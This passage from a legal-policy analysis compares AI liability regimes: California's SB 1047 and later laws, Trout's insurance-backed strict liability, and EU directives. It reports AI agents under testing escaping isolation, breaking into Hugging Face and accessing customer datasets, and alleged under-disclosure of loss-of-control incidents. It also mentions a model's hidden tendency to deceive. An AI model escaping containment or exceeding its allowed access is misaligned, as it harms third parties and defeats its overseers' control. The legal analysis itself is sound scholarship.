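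The $500 million threshold defined the disasters that developers had to guard against, but the attorney general could sue over less. He could seek the penalty if a developer broke the rules and its model did $1 million of damage as a result, or if the violation created an imminent threat to public safety, even if nobody had been hurt yet.

It is less clear what victims would have received. Penalties would have gone to a state law-enforcement fund. Earlier versions of the bill provided for damages "to persons aggrieved", but the final version just lists "monetary damages" among the things the attorney general could recover. Victims could still have sued on their own, because the bill left all existing rights in place. California already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) pointed out.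 Having the developer's protocol, test records and audit reports would have made such a lawsuit much easier.

### How the liability terms changed

The March 2024 version required a developer to decide before training whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities, and to certify its answer under penalty of perjury. A developer that made an honest mistake would count as compliant if it reported the error promptly and stopped using the model. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of development costs, excluding labour, even if nobody had been harmed. The Senate Judiciary Committee then added punitive damages.

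In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed removing the exemption for models whose developers vouched for them and requiring outside audits.

The largest changes to liability came on August 15. Calvin describes them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written from the perspective of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Wiener also dropped the perjury clause and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. The bill had required a developer's protocol to give reasonable assurance that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk. After the change, a developer that had taken reasonable care would not be liable even if its model turned out to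 be dangerous.

The change to penalties probably mattered more, because a penalty that applies before a disaster can influence a judgment-proof company. The $20 billion company in the earlier example gains $100 million a year from a safety programme that costs $300 million. Suppose that its model cost $1 billion to train and that skipping the programme broke the bill's rules. If the attorney general caught the company every year, the $300 million penalty for repeat violations would make the programme worth buying. After the August change, the company would owe no penalty for skipping the programme until it caused harm or an imminent threat. If the harm was a $200 billion disaster, the company would be bankrupt even without the penalty, so the penalty would give it no further reason to buy the programme.

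The attorney general could still have asked a court to stop a dangerous violation early. Calvin says the bar for such an order is high, since California courts grant one only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

### The arguments and the veto

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm, since a developer can't foresee or block every misuse. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones". Calvin answered that a developer would be liable only if its model had made a real contribution to the harm, and not if a criminal could have done the same thing just as easily without it.

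The Chamber of Commerce has a reasonable point about misuse, but its argument doesn't work for an AI agent that causes harm on its own, because there is no malicious user to sue. Trout takes the opposite position even on misuse, since he would make the developer the only defendant.

Supporters thought the bill asked for very little. The Assembly committee called its requirements the "bare minimum" and noted that they broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called the bill "a very sensible approach". The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, supported it but wanted to remove the $500 million threshold, because testers can hardly tell in advance whether a cyberattack would do $500 million of damage or $50 million.

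The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Elon Musk supported it and Nancy Pelosi, the San Francisco congresswoman, opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

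Newsom's message did not discuss the liability terms, and he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection, about small specialised models, would apply only partly to Trout's scheme. Trout's liability rule depends on what happened, not on the model's size, so a small model that caused a disaster could fall under it. But somebody has to decide in advance which companies must buy insurance, and a law that picks only the frontier developers would miss the small specialised models.

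### SB 1047 beside Trout's scheme

The final bill differed from Trout's 2024 proposal on almost every point:

| | SB 1047 | Trout |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must prove | The developer broke a safety rule, usually by failing to take reasonable care | The model caused the loss |
| Who sues | The attorney general; victims under existing law | Victims |
| Who can be sued | The developer; others under existing law | The developer only |
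| Limit on payment | None on damages; penalties up to 10% or 30% of computing cost | A legal cap, perhaps $200 billion |
| Insurance | Not required | Compulsory |
| Risks nobody can insure | No charge | A government fee |

SB 1047's biggest gap is its lack of an insurance requirement. Neither the committees' summaries of the March and June versions nor the final bill's rules for developers include one. Unlimited damages are worth little to victims if the developer has no money. The bill did let courts disregard a corporate structure that a company had set up to avoid liability. That would have helped victims recover damages from a rich company with a poor subsidiary, but not from a startup too small to pay.

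SB 1047 required several things that Trout hopes insurers will provide, including outside audits, written safety plans and prompt incident reports. Because the bill made these legal requirements, they did not depend on anyone being willing to sell a policy. An insurer would have a stronger reason to be thorough than an auditor, because the insurer loses money when it misses something. But insurers may not sell enough cover to care about a catastrophe, and an auditor can start work without billions of dollars of capital.

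### Weil's criticism

Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, supported the bill's safety rules but wanted strict liability as well. He was writing in May, before the main amendments. He argued that because nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, a developer could follow every recognised practice and still cause a disaster. The attorney general would then struggle to prove that the developer should have taken a precaution nobody had thought of yet. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay anyway, so it would have a reason to look for new safety methods.

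The records the bill required would have made many cases easier to prove by showing whether a company followed its plan. They could not have solved this problem, because even good records don't reveal a safer plan that no one had invented. The August change to a reasonable care standard also moved the bill further from what Weil wanted.

Weil is less convincing on innovation. He argues that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so any AI system whose benefits exceed its costs should still be profitable. That assumes developers collect most of the benefits. If a model helps cure a disease, most of the gain goes to patients, not the company that trained it, yet under strict liability the company would have to pay for all the harm the model causes. Developers might then not build some worthwhile models, although this objection is weaker for models that could plausibly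 cause a catastrophe.

Weil also criticised basing the penalties on the cost of training a model, which may have little to do with its danger. Two models that each cost $1 billion to train would face the same maximum penalty even if one was a hundred times more likely to cause a disaster. He wanted the penalties to reflect the uninsurable risk instead, and the bill to adopt his versions of punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

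### After the veto

California's next attempt, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, dropped the duty of care. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety plans, report serious incidents, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Late amendments cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have been about $10 million even for the cheapest covered model.

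New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. The state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are trivial for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The two laws may still help plaintiffs, because a court can compare a company's published safety plan with what the company did.

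Liability has fared better elsewhere. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers under federal law. The federal backstop that CSIS proposes would provide money for losses beyond private insurance, which SB 1047 never did.

Some states are also using existing law against AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence and strict liability among the claims. Florida did not need a new statute to make the strict liability claim, though a court may reject it.

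### The Hugging Face lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face that July. The agents were undergoing a cybersecurity test and should have been isolated from the internet. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards.

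An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the state was singling the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

The lawsuit relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted each of the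 roughly 700 agents as one violation, the penalties would total $3.5 million. They could be far larger if the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading safety promise.

That month, several advocacy groups sued OpenAI and four other AI companies under the same competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not damages.

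SB 1047 would have given California a more direct claim, though not an easy one. OpenAI's experimental models were almost certainly large enough for the bill to cover. But the ban on using a model that poses an unreasonable risk exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI could have argued that it was running an evaluation. California would have replied that testing dangerous models in a poorly contained environment is not reasonable. It could also have relied on the rules that began to apply before training, which had no such exemption. Those required the developer to follow its own safety protocol and take reasonable care against critical harm, so the alleged breach of internal policies would have been valuable evidence.

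The state would then have had to connect the violation to an injury or an imminent threat. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which might count as misappropriation of property. If California had won, the penalty for a model that cost $1 billion to train could have reached $100 million.

The bill's reporting rule might have mattered more than the penalty. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any incident that clearly increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted on its own. California alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has publicly disclosed only 27 cases. Not all of them would have met the bill's definition, but the attorney general would probably have heard about the worst ones early, perhaps before July.

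Under Trout's rule, somebody would first have to decide whether the break-in was a CAIO. It caused no catastrophic loss, so it would qualify only if it easily could have. There is a fairly good case that it could have, because hundreds of agents had escaped during testing, as in Trout's own example, and were attacking a real company. If the break-in qualified, Hugging Face would have to prove only its losses and that the agents caused them. Most of California's allegations, about ignored warnings and broken policies, would be irrelevant to that claim. Customers whose datasets the agents accessed could sue OpenAI but not Hugging Face, even if Hugging Face's poor security had contributed.

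The payment would probably be small, so the rule would barely punish OpenAI. Trout would expect the insurer to apply the pressure. The insurer might have inspected the test environment beforehand and would certainly want to inspect it afterwards.

Weil would also let Hugging Face recover its losses without proving carelessness, if the court treated the testing as abnormally dangerous. He would then add punitive damages for the larger disaster that the break-in pointed to. A jury might put the uninsurable harm that OpenAI should have expected at $2 billion, as in the clinical-trial example. If Hugging Face's losses were the only compensable harm OpenAI should have expected, Hugging Face would receive the whole $2 billion. But OpenAI's agents seem to have escaped often. If OpenAI should have expected 80 incidents, each doing the same amount of compensable harm, Weil's formula would divide the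 $2 billion among them and give Hugging Face $25 million. Under the Supreme Court's single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, an award of that size would require only about $3 million in actual losses.

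## The European Union: easier proof for people harmed by AI

SB 1047 relied on the state's attorney general to sue AI developers, whereas the European Union has mostly tried to help injured people win their own lawsuits. Since 2020 its institutions have produced a resolution that never became law, a proposal that the European Commission withdrew, and a directive that starts to apply on 9 December 2026. The resolution, the oldest of the three, was the most like Trout's scheme.

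### The Parliament's 2020 plan

The European Parliament can't normally propose laws, but it can ask the Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. In October 2020, Parliament voted 626 to 25 to ask for a law on AI liability. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) included a draft law that, like Trout's proposal, combined strict liability for high-risk AI systems with compulsory insurance and a cap on liability.

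Trout would let victims sue only the developer, whereas the Parliament focused on making *operators* liable. If a bank used an AI system and benefited from it, while another company kept updating the system and supplying its data, both would be operators. Victims could demand the full amount from either, and the operators would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. If the company supplying the updates had also made the system, victims would usually sue it under product liability law instead.

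The Parliament compared an operator to a car's owner. That makes sense for a delivery robot, because the business using it decides where it goes and who watches it. It makes less sense for a frontier model, because a bank using one can do little about the model's hidden tendency to deceive people.

The draft would have made an operator pay at most €2 million for deaths and injuries, and €1 million for damaged property and some other economic losses. Trout's illustrative cap of $200 billion is tens of thousands of times higher. One of the draft's explanatory paragraphs suggests that its caps applied to each victim, but the article on compensation makes all the victims of one operation of the system share them. If an AI system injured 1,000 people at once, they would get at most €2,000 each on average.

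Insurers could probably have sold such small policies easily, but they would have had little reason to send engineers to inspect a model when they could lose at most €3 million. For larger disasters, the Parliament encouraged member states to set up temporary compensation funds. It opposed using public money at EU level to fill gaps in insurance.

The Parliament left the list of high-risk systems blank for the Commission to fill in and review at least every six months. Trout's liability rule needs no such list, because it depends on the event rather than the type of system. The Parliament's list would have given operators and insurers more certainty. But a system missing from the list would have faced strict liability only after repeated serious incidents, so strict liability would not have helped with a first catastrophe. Until then, the system's operator could have escaped liability by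 proving that it had taken care.

### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would still have required victims to show fault, roughly as under SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, but courts would have made this easier. It contained no strict liability, insurance requirement or cap.

Suppose a building company lets an AI-controlled crane work outside the area its instructions allow, and the crane injures a passer-by. Assume that the crane's software counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety. The passer-by would first ask the building company or the software's provider for its records. If they refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing anyone, if she had enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court would limit the order to necessary evidence and could protect trade secrets.

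If the company then defied a court order during the lawsuit, the court would presume the breach of the duty of care that the records were meant to prove. The company could still produce evidence to the contrary.

The passer-by would also have to connect the company's fault to the crane's behaviour. Normally this might require an expert to explain why the software moved the crane as it did. Under the proposal, the court would presume the connection if:

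- the company had broken a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of injury
- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI system did
- the passer-by proved that the system's behaviour had injured her.

Ignoring the limits on where the crane could work would satisfy the first two conditions, but failing to file a form with a regulator would not. The company could rebut this presumption too, and the court would not apply it if the passer-by could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the connection herself. For AI systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the connection was excessively difficult to prove.

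These rules would have helped victims when someone had been careless and the evidence was hard to get, but not when a developer followed every rule and still caused a disaster. Weil made the same complaint about SB 1047. To use the presumption against the provider of a high-risk system, a victim would have had to show a breach of particular AI Act requirements, such as those on training data, human oversight or cybersecurity.

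The Commission had also considered strict liability with compulsory insurance. In its public consultation, which drew 233 responses, citizens, consumer groups and academic institutions strongly supported this combination, while most businesses called strict liability disproportionate. The Commission postponed the decision because national legal traditions differed and because AI products that could endanger the general public were not yet widely available. It promised to review the need for both measures five years after the deadline for national laws, or seven years after the directive took effect. Even if the directive had taken effect in 2023, the review would not have been due until 2030.

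Some of the pressure for a stronger law came from the European Parliament. Its history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, describes a September 2024 study by the Parliament's research service. The study proposed covering general-purpose AI, discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability, and recommended replacing the directive with a regulation on all software. But in May 2025 the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and asked the committee in charge to reject it.

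By then the Commission had announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Its official reason, quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, was "No foreseeable agreement". The announcement came in February 2025, just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have mattered, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The withdrawal became official in October 2025.

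Both sides complained about fragmentation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have produced different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the Parliament, said that dropping it would leave "a fragmented patchwork of 27 different national legal systems", as quoted in SCL's *European Commission issues work programme for 2025*. Virkkunen had a point, since the proposal left each country to define fault and let it keep rules more generous to victims, but her objection is a better argument for a uniform regulation than for abandoning the directive.

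### The Product Liability Directive

The EU did update its 1985 law on defective products. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market from that day. A model released in November 2026 would stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial later modification would probably bring it under the new ones.

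Software now counts as a product, even if customers only use it through the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. Information is not a product, so a developer whose model explained how to make a pathogen might argue that the information, not the software, caused the harm.

The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning, and a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Under Trout's rule, victims would not have to prove a defect.

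The revised Product Liability Directive includes much of the help with evidence that the withdrawn proposal would have offered. A claimant with a plausible case can demand relevant evidence, and if the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes one if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such defects. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage, without having to explain how the AI system works. Manufacturers can rebut all of these presumptions.

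Manufacturers also have a *development-risk defence*, which frees them from liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, including any period when they still controlled the product. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the company knew. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

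This defence weakens strict liability for failures nobody has seen before, which are the most worrying ones in AI. However, it applies only if nobody could have discovered the defect, so a developer can't rely on it just because nobody knew how to fix the problem. After the Hugging Face break-in, a developer could hardly claim that it was scientifically impossible to discover that agents might escape and attack other companies.

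Only *natural persons* (human beings, not companies) have a right to compensation. An insurer that has paid someone's medical bills can take over that person's claim, which partly answers Geistfeld's worry about the public paying twice for the same cover. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. They can't claim for property they use only for work, any data they use professionally, or *pure economic loss*, meaning lost money that doesn't result from an injury or from damage to their own property or data.

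### A power-grid attack

Suppose a European software company builds an agent on an American developer's model, and a grid company uses it to balance the electricity supply. Hackers exploit a flaw in the model, take over the agent and black out a region for three days in winter. The blackout injures 1,000 residents, bursts frozen pipes in people's homes and shuts down factories. The figures below are invented:

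| Loss | Amount | Product Liability Directive | Trout's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured residents | €50 million | Covered | Covered |
| Damaged homes | €30 million | Covered | Covered |
| Ruined factory equipment | €100 million | Not covered | Covered |
| Lost factory production | €2 billion | Not covered | Covered |

Under the directive, the residents could sue the software company for its defective agent, the American developer for its defective model, or both. Each would be liable for the full €80 million, and whichever paid could try to recover a share from the other. Instead of pursuing the developer in America, the residents could sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. If the agent had broken cybersecurity rules meant to prevent such attacks, the court would presume it was defective. The hackers' part in the disaster would not reduce what the companies owed.

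The factories could recover nothing under the product liability directive. It would cover the lost wages of a worker hurt in the blackout, but not those of a colleague sent home because the machines had stopped. The factories might still sue under their contracts or under national negligence law. The AI Liability Directive would have helped them, since it covered businesses and any loss that national law compensates. Its withdrawal therefore hurts businesses more than injured residents, who can rely on product liability.

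Under Trout's rule, the blackout would probably count as a Critical AI Occurrence, because it involved a large loss and critical infrastructure. Residents and factories could sue the developer, but not the software company or the grid company. A $2 billion insurance policy would cover most of their losses.

The directive would also give the developer a much weaker incentive to prevent the attack. If the blackout had a 1% chance each year, a fix that halved that chance would prevent an average of €10.9 million in losses a year. The fix would save the developer at most €400,000 a year in liability under the directive, unless the factories could also recover their losses under national law.

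### Everyday harms and catastrophes

The directive is better than Trout's rule for everyday harms, which Trout's rule would not cover. Someone injured by a faulty medical AI system doesn't have to show that the accident could have been a catastrophe. The directive also forbids contracts and national laws from capping liability, so a badly injured person can claim in full. And because several companies can be liable, a victim can sue another if one goes bankrupt.

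That last advantage shrinks as the disaster grows. Nobody in the chain has to carry insurance, and a $200 billion disaster could bankrupt the developer, the software company and the importer. Member states are allowed but not required to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money.

The directive also has a gap for models that escape during testing. A manufacturer owes nothing if it proves it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. OpenAI could probably have used this defence after the Hugging Face break-in, at least for experimental models it had never released or used commercially in Europe. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive anyway, because it is a company. Developers may keep more of their strongest models for internal use, which would make this gap more important.

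A defect is also hard to prove when someone deliberately misuses an AI agent. If the hackers had used an ordinary agent to break into the grid, instead of hijacking the grid's own, the residents would have had to argue that the agent was defective because it helped the hackers. The public may well be entitled to expect an agent to refuse such requests, but no manufacturer can promise that it always will.

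Europe already treats nuclear power much as Trout would treat AI. The Paris Convention of 1960, which covers much of western Europe, makes the operator of a nuclear plant solely liable without proof of fault and lets countries cap that liability. It also requires the operator to have insurance or another financial guarantee. The American Price-Anderson Act is similar in these respects. The Product Liability Directive leaves nuclear accidents to such conventions.

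A European country could not simply copy this arrangement for AI. The Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*) bars member states from adopting stricter or weaker rules on the matters it covers. A national law that capped a developer's liability for residents' injuries, or stopped residents from suing the software company, would conflict with it. The EU would first have to create an exemption for AI catastrophes like the one for nuclear accidents.

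The nuclear model may also fit AI less well than it seems. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, classes nuclear accidents as relatively simple because investigators can usually identify the victims and the place, even though the effects last for years. She puts attacks on critical infrastructure in a more complex category, alongside financial crises, where governments have to respond quickly and have strong incentives to act alone. If a blackout spread from Germany into Poland and Czechia, courts in three countries could apply different rules to the factories' losses, while most of the developer's assets were in the United States.
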